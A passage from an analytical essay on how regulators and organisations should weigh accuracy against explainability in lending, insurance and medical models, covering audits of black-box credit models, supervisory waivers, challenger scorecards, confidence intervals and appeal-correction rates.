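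A regulator would also have to decide what "as well" means, because two models almost never make the same number of mistakes. If the regulator treated differences of up to one percentage point as a tie, the lender would have to switch to the scorecard and misjudge 100 more people. Choosing that margin means deciding how much accuracy an explanation is worth, a judgement the rule seemed to make unnecessary.

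Someone also has to find the interpretable model. A company can't prove that no good one exists, because nobody can search every possible scorecard. A regulator would need the company's data and a team of analysts to produce one itself. A workable rule would require the company to search seriously and document the search. A rule that requires companies to report how well an interpretable model performs depends on the same effort, because a company that wants to keep its black box can build a poor scorecard and truthfully report that it did badly.

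### A game between a lender and a regulator

Rudin's rule doesn't cover cases where the black box really is better. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses such cases as a game between a regulator, who sets limits, and a lender, who knows more and chooses a model within those limits. Their interests partly differ. For example, a lender may prefer a model that understates risk because deposit insurance protects the lender from some of the consequences of bad loans.

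In their 2021 draft, the game has five stages:

1. The regulator decides which kinds of model the lender may use and what an audit will examine.
2. The lender receives data about borrowers and trains its model.
3. The lender uses the model, and the regulator sees a rough result, such as the share of risky borrowers who default.
4. The regulator audits the model using a short summary of how it behaves.
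5. The lender and the public gain or lose. A lender that fails the audit faces an unlimited penalty, so no lender risks failing.

When the regulator writes the rules, it doesn't know what conditions the model will face or which lenders want to distort their predictions. Later, it can't fully examine the model because the model is too complex or the lender's secrets are protected. It also can't judge the model by the default rate alone, since either excessive risk-taking or a recession could cause many defaults. If the regulator punished lenders for every bad result, honest lenders would protect themselves by refusing loans to too many people.

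A simplified case shows the choice the regulator faces. Suppose 10% of a certain group of borrowers default in an average year, and the rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of $s$ percentage points. The lender learns this year's rate before it builds its model. If the regulator leaves it free, it understates the rate by $b$ points so that it can lend more. The regulator could instead fix the prediction at 10% in advance. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the expected losses are

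$$\text{free model: } b^2, \qquad \text{fixed simple model: } s^2$$

With $s = 2$, the fixed model has a loss of 4. A lender that distorts by one point has a loss of only 1, so the regulator should allow the complex model. A second lender that distorts by three points ($b = 3$) has a loss of 9, so the regulator should restrict the complex model. In a bad year when 13% of borrowers default, the first lender predicts 12%, which is much closer than the fixed model's 10%. The second lender also predicts 10% that year. In an average year it predicts 7%, while the fixed model correctly predicts 10%.

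This comparison underrates simple models if we treat every interpretable model as fixed. A lender can refit a scorecard every year, and a regulator who can read the whole scorecard can check the new version for distortion. The relevant $s$ is then only the variation that the refitted scorecard can't capture. If that is half a point, the loss from requiring a scorecard falls to 0.25, and the regulator should require it even at $b = 1$.

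The 2023 version of the paper states the condition more generally. Let $f_L$ be the prediction the lender would like to use and $f_R$ the one the regulator would like. The regulator can follow only a weighted sum of a few facts, $x'\beta$. Allowing a complex model with an audit is better for the regulator than requiring a simple one if

$$\min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f_L - f_R - x'\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f_R - x'\beta)^2\big]$$

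The left side is the part of the disagreement that the audit misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal prediction that a simple model misses. The audit and the simple model may use different facts. If a simple model can match the ideal prediction, the right side is zero and the condition can't hold, so the regulator loses nothing by requiring the simple model. The theory therefore supports Rudin's rule in the cases that the rule covers. Blattner and colleagues write in the abstract of the paper's 2024 version that banning complexity is inefficient if misalignment is limited and complex algorithms perform sufficiently better.

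Some disagreements give no reason to restrict complexity. Suppose a developer tunes a diagnostic model for its average customer, but one hospital's patients are unusually old. If both want accurate risk estimates for every kind of patient, a flexible model with enough data can satisfy both. A simple model has to trade accuracy on some kinds of patient for accuracy on others, and the best trade-off for the average customer may be wrong for the hospital.

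### Aiming the audit

An auditor who can examine only a few features of a model has to pick the right ones. The 2021 draft illustrates this with a lender that earns high fees from people who use most of their credit card limit, and so wants to approve more of them.

Suppose half of all applicants have defaulted before and, independently of that, a fifth are heavy card users. A past default adds 20 percentage points to someone's true risk, and heavy card use adds 10. The lender builds a model that ignores card use. An auditor has time to compare average predictions for two groups:

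| | True risk | Lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| *General summary* | | |
| No past default | 10% | 10% |
| Past default | 30% | 30% |
| *Targeted audit* | | |
| Light card use | 18% | 20% |
| Heavy card use | 28% | 20% |

A general summary of the model focuses on past defaults, because they explain most of the variation in its predictions. The lender passes an audit based on that summary, even though it has lowered the predicted risk for heavy card users by eight points and raised everyone else's by two to hide the change. If its cut-off is 15%, it will now approve heavy card users with no past default, whose true risk is 18%. An audit that examines card use exposes the distortion, although card use explains much less of the variation than past defaults do.

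Common explanation tools are closer to the general summary, so a regulator that asks for a SHAP chart of the most important inputs may learn a lot about the model but miss the problem it was worried about. But a targeted audit works only if the regulator knows what to suspect and roughly what an undistorted model would predict. The audit can also miss distortions more complicated than its summary, such as one that affects only heavy users who have also defaulted before.

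### The results on credit cards

The 2021 draft left out the results on real borrowers because the company that supplied the data was still reviewing them. In the July 2023 version, Blattner and colleagues report tests on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each person. They trained a boosted ensemble to predict who would repay over two years and tested it on a fifth of the files. The simulated lender approved anyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying.

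The first regulator they simulated wanted similar scores for minority and other applicants. Each audit examined five variables, and the simple alternative was a linear formula with five variables:

| | Approval gap, in percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Black box, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Black box, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
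| Simple formula, lender's version | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple formula, regulator's version | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

Both audited black boxes had smaller approval gaps and smaller errors than either simple formula. The general audit focused on late payments and debt collection. The targeted audit also covered credit limits and card use, which were more closely related to minority status.

A second simulated regulator cared about losses in a recession. The audited black boxes again beat the simple formula that this regulator would have chosen, both in good times and in the recession. Targeting the audit made little difference, because the general and targeted audits examined similar signs of past trouble with credit. In the recession, the error was 0.1564 with the general audit and 0.1555 with the targeted one.

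These results are good evidence that an audited black box can beat a formula with five variables, but much weaker evidence against interpretable models. A linear formula with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the unaudited black box's 0.0934, so about 85% of the five-variable formula's extra error came from discarding the other variables. Even a commercial credit score, used alone, had an error of 0.1031, the same as the black box after the targeted audit. That score isn't necessarily interpretable, but its result suggests that the five-variable formula was easy to beat. Blattner and colleagues found the same pattern with formulas of ten and twenty variables, but they didn't test an additive model or a carefully built scorecard.

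The regulator in the model also values explanations only as a way to control the lender. A lender could pass the targeted audit and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused them a loan. If Vredenburgh is right that people are owed reasons, an audit can't replace those reasons, however well it protects applicants as a group.

### Waivers for clearly better models

In a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which gives their own views and isn't official policy, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a middle course. They argue that financial supervisors' rules on models should openly recognise that explainability and performance can conflict. They note that under present guidelines, supervisors demand closer checks on riskier models and often treat complexity as a source of risk, so explainability matters most for the models that lack it.

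For critical activities, they start from the position that a bank could have to use an inherently explainable model, or at least explain a black box with sufficiently informative methods, probably more than one. Developers might also have to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler challenger models under various conditions.

The more significant proposal is a waiver. A supervisor could allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The bank would need safeguards such as these:

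- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stricter control of data and more human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions
- for uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, a plan for withdrawing the model quickly if it proves faulty

The waiver sets a stricter test for black boxes than Rudin's rule does. Under her rule, the lender could use its black box because the model makes 100 fewer mistakes than the scorecard. Under the waiver, the lender would have to show that 100 in 10,000 is a significant improvement, and then pay for the safeguards. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give no figure for "significantly" and no way to measure whether a shortfall in explainability is "limited", so two supervisors could reach opposite decisions about this lender.

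The safeguards mostly protect against a model that breaks down. A model that wrongly refused the same applicant every time would still pass a repeatability test, which checks only whether she gets the same answer on different days. Human oversight helps only if the staff can recognise mistakes. A supervisor also could not waive duties that other laws impose, so an American bank with a waiver would still have to give refused applicants specific reasons.

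Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate capital requirements, the minimum funding a bank must have from its owners, or in similar forms, to absorb losses. A bank that estimates lower risk can usually operate with less capital, so it gains directly from understating risk, and $b$ in the game above may be large. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk and loan, or setting a stricter "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement.

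Suppose the standard method requires €100 million and the bank's model calculates €60 million. With an illustrative floor of 70%, the bank needs €70 million, and with a stricter floor of 85% for opaque models, it needs €85 million. The floor limits the damage from a distorted model without anyone having to understand the model. It also reduces the reward for building an accurate one, because a bank whose true requirement is €60 million still needs €85 million under the stricter floor. No such floor exists for an individual loan decision, where the harm is a wrong answer about one person.

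### What insurance supervisors suggest

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published its own guidance in July 2025. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where the systems strongly affect customers or the insurer's solvency. The guidance lists several ways to manage complexity, including using only simple, explainable systems or combining a complex system with tools such as SHAP and LIME. An insurer that can't reach the desired level of explainability should consider extra controls on data and human oversight, and document them.

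The proposed bank waiver requires a complex model to perform clearly better, but the summary of the options in the insurance guidance mentions no such test. An insurer could therefore use an opaque model that predicts no better than a simple one, as long as it added safeguards. Either Rudin's rule or a duty to justify complexity would prevent this.

One of the insurance options avoids much of the conflict. An insurer could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models, which would make all the decisions. Our lender could likewise use its black box to find the 400 applicants whom it classifies correctly and the scorecard doesn't. If many of them had recently moved to better-paid jobs, the lender could add a line for that to the scorecard. The scorecard would then gain some of the black box's extra accuracy, and applicants could still read it. The rest would be lost,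 and in fields such as image recognition that could be most of it.

### Regulators with too few experts

All of this requires staff who can judge a company's evidence, because a regulator that can't tell a serious search for a scorecard from a token one will approve both. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say supervisors will have to train people to understand what firms submit about explainability, and call this "no trivial task", because even inherently interpretable models can be hard to follow.

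A regulator needs little expertise to check that a lender uses a scorecard with no more than twenty lines, but much more to decide whether the lender's black box deserves a waiver. So the regulators with the fewest experts have the best reason to require simple models, even though that approach may sacrifice the most accuracy. Gillis and colleagues likewise say that rules fixed in advance make most sense when later checks are very expensive. They also favour such rules when little accuracy is at stake or the company's interests differ sharply from the regulator's.

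A regulator can save money by auditing selectively. In an example from Gillis and colleagues, good and bad economic times are equally likely, and a lender chooses between a risky lending model and a conservative one. A quarter of the time, its data show that bad times are certain. The regulator wants the conservative model in those cases and the risky one otherwise, but the lender always earns more from the risky one. An audit of the lender's choice costs $c$, and the results, in arbitrary units, are:

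| | Regulator's benefit | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky model | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad result | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before every use | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad result | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

The ban makes the lender worse off and the regulator no better off. Auditing before every use is worthwhile only if an audit costs less than 0.75. Auditing only after a bad result is worthwhile if an audit costs up to 3, because the regulator audits a quarter as often and the lender still behaves well for fear of being caught.

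This works for reckless lending, since the regulator can see loans default. It works less well for wrongful refusals, which leave no such evidence. To catch those, a regulator would need another trigger, such as a large difference in approval rates between groups or an unusual number of successful complaints. Complaints depend on applicants learning enough about their refusals to object.

### Influence from industry

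A regulator may also come to see the problem as the companies do. The companies have the data and the specialists, may later hire the regulator's staff, and care more about each decision than the public does. Waivers are especially vulnerable to this pressure because a supervisor grants them one at a time, largely on the company's evidence. A bank that wants a waiver has a strong incentive to spend far more time tuning its black-box model than its scorecard, so that the scorecard looks less accurate by comparison.

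Even independent researchers depend on companies for data, as the delay to Blattner and colleagues' credit results shows. There is no sign that the data supplier changed the researchers' findings, but a regulator in the same position would depend on companies it is supposed to check.

Regulators could reduce the risk of company influence by publishing every waiver, with the measured difference in accuracy and the reasons for it. Competitors, academics and consumer groups could then dispute the decision, and a competitor with a better scorecard would have a commercial motive to do so. Rudin's reporting rule would supply many of the figures. A fixed rule gives companies fewer occasions to bargain, but they can still lobby when officials write it, and a bad rule may last longer than a bad waiver. The risk of influence doesn't favour leaving the choice to companies, because they could then set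 the limits without having to persuade a regulator.

### One rule for different companies

Uniform rules treat careful and careless companies alike. In the simplified game with $s = 2$, suppose half of all lenders distort their models by one point and half by three. If the regulator lets everyone use a complex model, the average loss is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. If it restricts everyone, the loss is 4. If it could tell the lenders apart and restrict only those that distort by three points, the average loss would be (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5.

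A uniform restriction is therefore better than no restriction here, although it harms the honest lenders' customers. The regulator would gain another 1.5 from knowing which lenders to trust, so an audit that provides this knowledge for less is worth paying for. A lender's record could also provide some of it, so a regulator might withdraw permission for complex models from any lender whose predictions repeatedly erred in the lender's favour.

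A single limit on complexity would ignore differences between types of decision. The citizens' juries, for example, wanted different balances between accuracy and explainability for strokes and for criminal justice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose matching the required explainability to the risk of each use, which many banks already rate. But a bank's rating may not reflect the risk to applicants. A €2,000 loan hardly affects the bank's safety, but a refusal may matter a great deal to the person who needed the money.

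### Whose values the regulator applies

Unelected officials have no special insight into how many extra mistakes an explanation is worth. They also have their own interests. A supervisor is likely to face more blame for a bank failure than for thousands of people who couldn't get loans, so it may demand explanations that reassure supervisors and neglect the ones that applicants could use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that existing guidelines on managing models don't explicitly cover firms' responsibility to the customers affected. Most of the requirements concern the people inside the firm who govern, build and check the models.

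Companies have an even weaker claim to make this judgement, since they profit from the answer and don't have to justify it publicly. An agency can act under a law that an elected parliament passed, consult the people affected, publish its reasons and face review by a court. These procedures don't guarantee a good decision, but they let a refused applicant challenge the rule as well as the refusal. They work best when the law states whose interests the agency must consider. A body responsible only for the safety of banks, for example, shouldn't decide alone how much accuracy to give up so that borrowers can get an explanation.

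An agency's aims can also change with the government. The first regulator in the credit card study wanted to narrow the approval gap between minority and other applicants. Regulation B no longer supports that aim, because the CFPB has removed disparate-impact liability. An audit aimed at the gap would still work as well technically as it did before. A legislature that wants such audits to continue under later governments would have to write their purpose into the statute.

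## What evidence the choice should rest on

Whoever sets the balance between accuracy and explainability needs to know how each option would affect people. The usual evidence is a chart that plots models by accuracy and interpretability, so that a manager or official can pick a point on the curve. Fazelpour argues that such charts don't show a conflict between values, because they describe models in isolation.

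### What the curve leaves out

The chart may show how accurately models predict the wrong thing. Developers often can't record the outcome they care about, so they train the model to predict a stand-in. In a health care example that Fazelpour cites, the model predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed, but costs were an especially unreliable guide for Black patients. If a black box predicted costs better than a scorecard did, it would look better on the chart but might be no better at finding the sickest patients.

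Measures of interpretability have the same weakness. A developer can count the branches of a decision tree, but the count doesn't show whether the tree helps anyone. Fazelpour mentions a study in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple tree had produced them.

The chart also leaves out the staff who use the model. Research on human teams has found that a group's performance depends only weakly on its members' individual ability, and that the best group may not include the best individuals. Performance depends more on whether the members make different mistakes and share what they know. Fazelpour applies this to AI and describes design methods that make a model less accurate by itself but make its joint decisions with staff more accurate, for example by helping staff predict when the model will fail.

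An update can improve a model overall but make it worse on cases where staff had good reason to rely on it. A developer can avoid this by keeping the new version consistent with what staff have learned about the old one, though this gives up some accuracy.

Fazelpour uses these points to answer London, arguing that even if accurate decisions matter most in medicine, a hospital might make more of them with a less accurate model. The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Fazelpour also defines interpretability broadly enough to include consistent updates, and gains from those are not a reason to use a scorecard. An organisation therefore has to test its own system.

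### Build a serious challenger

Before anyone builds a model, the organisation should write down the outcome it wants to predict, how it will measure accuracy, and how large a difference in accuracy would matter. Otherwise it can later pick whichever measure favours the model it wants.

It then needs an interpretable challenger model that someone has really tried to make accurate. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, spells out its advice against needless complexity in *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), a report on banks' capital models. Only a significant improvement in prediction justifies extra complexity, so banks should avoid:

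- too many inputs, or inputs that add no significant information
- unstructured data, such as free text, if conventional data predict about as well
- overly complex methods if simpler ones give similar results

This list suggests building several challengers, each removing one kind of complexity. Suppose the lender's black box uses 500 inputs and makes 1,500 mistakes. The same kind of model with 30 inputs makes 1,510, an additive model with those 30 inputs makes 1,540, and the one-page scorecard makes 1,600. Fitting the model on one page then accounts for 60 of the scorecard's 100 extra mistakes. The lender could instead adopt the additive model, which shows how each input counts and makes 40 more mistakes than the black box.

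The challenger's builders should have the same data, computing power and time as the black box's builders. They should try several interpretable methods and record what they tried. A separate team that earns a bonus for matching the black box's accuracy would have a better reason to search hard than the team that built the black box.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has since given more detailed instructions. It said in July 2025 that the new machine learning section of its guide to internal models aimed to ensure that models' performance justified their complexity. Under the guide (2026), staff independent of the developers must assess whether the complexity is justified. They should test the model on data not used to train it or choose its settings, and on data from a different period. They should also check how much the results depend on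 those settings and on chance in training.

Both documents are about capital models. But the EBA notes that banks must also give these models' ratings an essential role in approving credit, so the same tests can be relevant to loan decisions. Some banks told the EBA that they already use machine learning to build challenger models to compare with their existing ones. Using a scorecard to challenge a black box requires much the same work.

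Neither document specifies how large an improvement must be. The ECB also lets banks consider efficiency and their own organisational objectives, so a bank could try to justify a complex model partly by its own convenience.

### Report how certain the difference is

A difference of 100 mistakes is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends mainly on the cases where the models disagree. If only the black box is right about $n_1$ people and only the scorecard is right about $n_2$, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly

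$$(n_1 - n_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{n_1 + n_2}$$

For the lender, $n_1$ is 400 and $n_2$ is 300, so the black box prevents between about 48 and 152 mistakes per 10,000 applicants. If the lender had tested each model on a different group of 10,000 people, the interval would run from about 0 to 200. Testing both models on the same people halves the uncertainty without requiring more applicants.

A smaller lender with 1,000 test cases might find 40 that only the black box got right and 30 that only the explainable model got right. Its confidence interval would run from 6 more mistakes with the black box to 26 fewer, so it couldn't tell which model was better.

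The lender should report the same comparison for each group that might fare differently, such as the self-employed, even though estimates for small groups will be imprecise. It should also repeat the test on later applicants and under new conditions, such as a recession. Fazelpour notes that small differences in measured error don't necessarily make a significant difference in practice.

Past loans don't show how many refused applicants would have repaid. The lender could find out by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, although some of them would default.

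### Turn errors into harms

The lender's scorecard refuses 200 more applicants who would have repaid than the black box does, and approves 100 fewer who would default. If each default costs the lender and borrower a combined €6,000, the scorecard avoids €600,000 of harm from defaults. It then does less harm overall than the black box only if a wrongful refusal costs the applicant less than €3,000 on average.

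The report should show who bears each loss as well as the total. It should also state where the €3,000 and €6,000 figures come from, because they may affect the choice of model more than any measure of accuracy does.

### Test people and system together

If staff make the final decision, the organisation should measure how accurate their decisions are. It can randomly assign cases to staff working in four ways: alone, with the black box, with the black box and a post hoc explanation, and with the interpretable model. The cases should include some that each system gets wrong, and the organisation should report staff accuracy on those separately, as the X-ray experiments did.

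Fazelpour warns against judging explanations only by whether they make people rely on AI too much. If staff make many mistakes on their own, relying on a good system may improve decisions overall, even if they sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Comparing their decisions with those of staff working alone would show whether it does.

The trial should also record which mistakes staff and system share. Suppose loan officers are good at noticing out-of-date income figures but poor at judging unusual businesses. They can correct a model that fails on old figures much more easily than one that fails on unusual businesses, even if both make 1,500 mistakes. Fazelpour says current documentation of AI systems leaves out this kind of information and suggests borrowing from the way medical device makers study how people use their products.

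The ECB expects explanations of banks' models to be "robust, accurate and actionable". An actionable explanation is one that its recipient could use, for example to overrule the model. A trial can test this directly by counting how often staff correctly overrule the model.

### Count the errors left after challenge

The people affected can also find mistakes if they receive an explanation they can use. Suppose an explainable system is wrong in 12% of cases and a black box in 10%. (These figures are illustrative.) The number of errors that remain depends on how many get corrected after someone challenges the decision:

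| | Wrong at first | Share of errors corrected | Wrong after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable system | 12% | 30% | 8.4% |
| Black box | 10% | 10% | 9.0% |
| Explainable system, if explanations don't help | 12% | 10% | 10.8% |

The explainable system ends up more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the last. In general, if $e_X$ and $e_B$ are the error rates of the explainable system and the black box, and $c_X$ and $c_B$ are the shares of errors corrected, the explainable system leaves fewer errors when

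$$e_X(1 - c_X) < e_B(1 - c_B), \quad \text{or} \quad c_X > 1 - \frac{e_B}{e_X}(1 - c_B)$$

In the example, challenges must correct more than 25% of the explainable system's errors. The threshold is different for other systems, even if challenges always correct 10% of the black box's errors. The lender's explainable model is wrong 16% of the time and its black box 15%, so its threshold is only about 16%. The imaginary systems in the citizens' juries have error rates of 25% and 5%, so their threshold is 82%. Challenges could plausibly make up for a one-point loss of accuracy, but hardly for a 20-point loss.

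For a fair comparison, the black box should also have the best challenge procedure available to it. If the company let people check their data and submit new evidence, and this raised the black box's correction rate from 10% to 16%, both systems in the example would have an error rate of 8.4% after corrections.

The formula leaves out several things:

- **Wrongful reversals.** A persuasive applicant can get a correct decision overturned. If this happened to just 0.7% of the explainable system's correct decisions, and to none of the black box's, its advantage in the example would disappear.
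- **Mistakes nobody contests.** A borrower who wrongly gets a loan won't appeal. A quarter of the scorecard's 1,600 mistakes are of this kind, so challenges by applicants could never correct more than 75% of them.
- **Harm that a correction doesn't undo.** A job applicant who wins an appeal after the employer has filled the post may gain nothing.
- **Unequal use.** People with more time, education or money may be more likely to appeal, so the same correction rate can hide very different results for different groups.
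- **Later improvements.** One successful challenge may lead the developer to fix a fault that affects thousands of people.
- **The value of reasons in themselves.** If Vredenburgh is right, people have a claim to reasons even when these correct no errors.

### How often people contest decisions

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval, known as prior authorisation, before a treatment. Patients or doctors can appeal against a denial, and insurers publish some figures on these appeals. The figures cover decisions by people as well as by software, so they are only a rough guide to automated decisions.

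*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the American health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. Patients or doctors appealed against only 11.5% of denials, but insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reviewed on appeal. Appeals changed about 9% of all denials.

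We can't calculate the formula's correction rate from that 9%, because nobody knows how many denials were wrong. Assuming every reversal was justified, appeals corrected about 31% of the errors if 30 in every 100 denials were wrong, and about 15% if 60 were. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that a reversal may also mean that the original request lacked a document, in which case the insurer may have decided correctly with the information it had.

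KFF's figures for large insurers in 2025 show that the success rate of appeals varies by type of plan and by insurer. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Within Medicare Advantage, the rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

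The appeal procedure may explain some of this variation. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to examine appeals more carefully. An organisation that wants to correct more errors might therefore gain as much from independent review as from better explanations.

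The figures don't show whether clearer explanations lead more people to appeal or help them win. The 2025 reporting rules don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals or the reasons for their decisions, so a lender or employer can't take a correction rate from these data and has to measure its own.

A lender could start with files that contain known mistakes, such as a debt the person has already repaid. Each volunteer would receive a refusal letter based on one of these files, either from the explainable system or from the black box with its best explanation, and try to find the mistake. About 100 volunteers in each group would usually be enough to tell a 25% success rate from a 10% one. The lender could then randomly send real applicants one of two lawful letters and compare how many appeal, how many succeed, and how many of those later repay their loans. The second test matters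 because a volunteer paid to find a mistake may look much harder than someone who has just been refused a loan.

### Set a date for review

A justified choice can become a bad one when the applicants, the economy or the available models change. Whoever makes the choice should therefore set a date for repeating the tests and name the person responsible. The ECB expects banks to validate their capital models every year, check some complex ones more often, and review the explanation tools at least once a year.

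Some events should trigger an earlier review, such as a sudden rise in successful appeals, a major update to the model, or a new interpretable method that does well on similar data. The lender can also run a challenger model alongside the one in use, and would then notice when the accuracy it would give up had shrunk enough to justify switching. The EBA says that its rules on model changes don't prevent banks from letting challengers retrain themselves on new data, as long as the model used to calculate capital requirements stays the same.

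### Who should bear the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the choice of model depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a small lender can't tell from 1,000 test cases whether its scorecard or its black-box model is more accurate. The lender must use the scorecard if it has to justify the more complex model, but it may keep the black box if someone else has to justify requiring an explainable one.

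The EBA and the ECB ask banks to justify a model's complexity. London argues that in medicine, whoever would give up accuracy should have to justify doing so. Each rule suits different decisions. In lending and hiring, the company holds the data and profits from the model, so it should have to show that the black box does significantly better. In diagnosis, doctor and patient want the same result, so once a black box has improved patients' outcomes in a good trial, anyone who wants to replace it with a less accurate system should have to show what patients would gain.

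Whoever can produce the evidence most easily should be responsible for producing it. The developer can build the challenger models and report the results, and the deployer can test the system with its own staff and count successful appeals. A regulator can rerun some of the tests. The applicant shouldn't have to prove that a better model exists, since she can't see the data or query the model used to refuse her.

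The main objection is that gathering proof takes time, and people lose out if a better model is delayed. An organisation can limit the delay by running the quickest tests first. If a scorecard matches the black box on past data for every group, a lender can adopt it without a long trial of the black box. If the black box looks clearly better, the lender can use it for a randomly chosen share of applicants while collecting the remaining evidence, as long as it can still give each of them the reasons the law requires.
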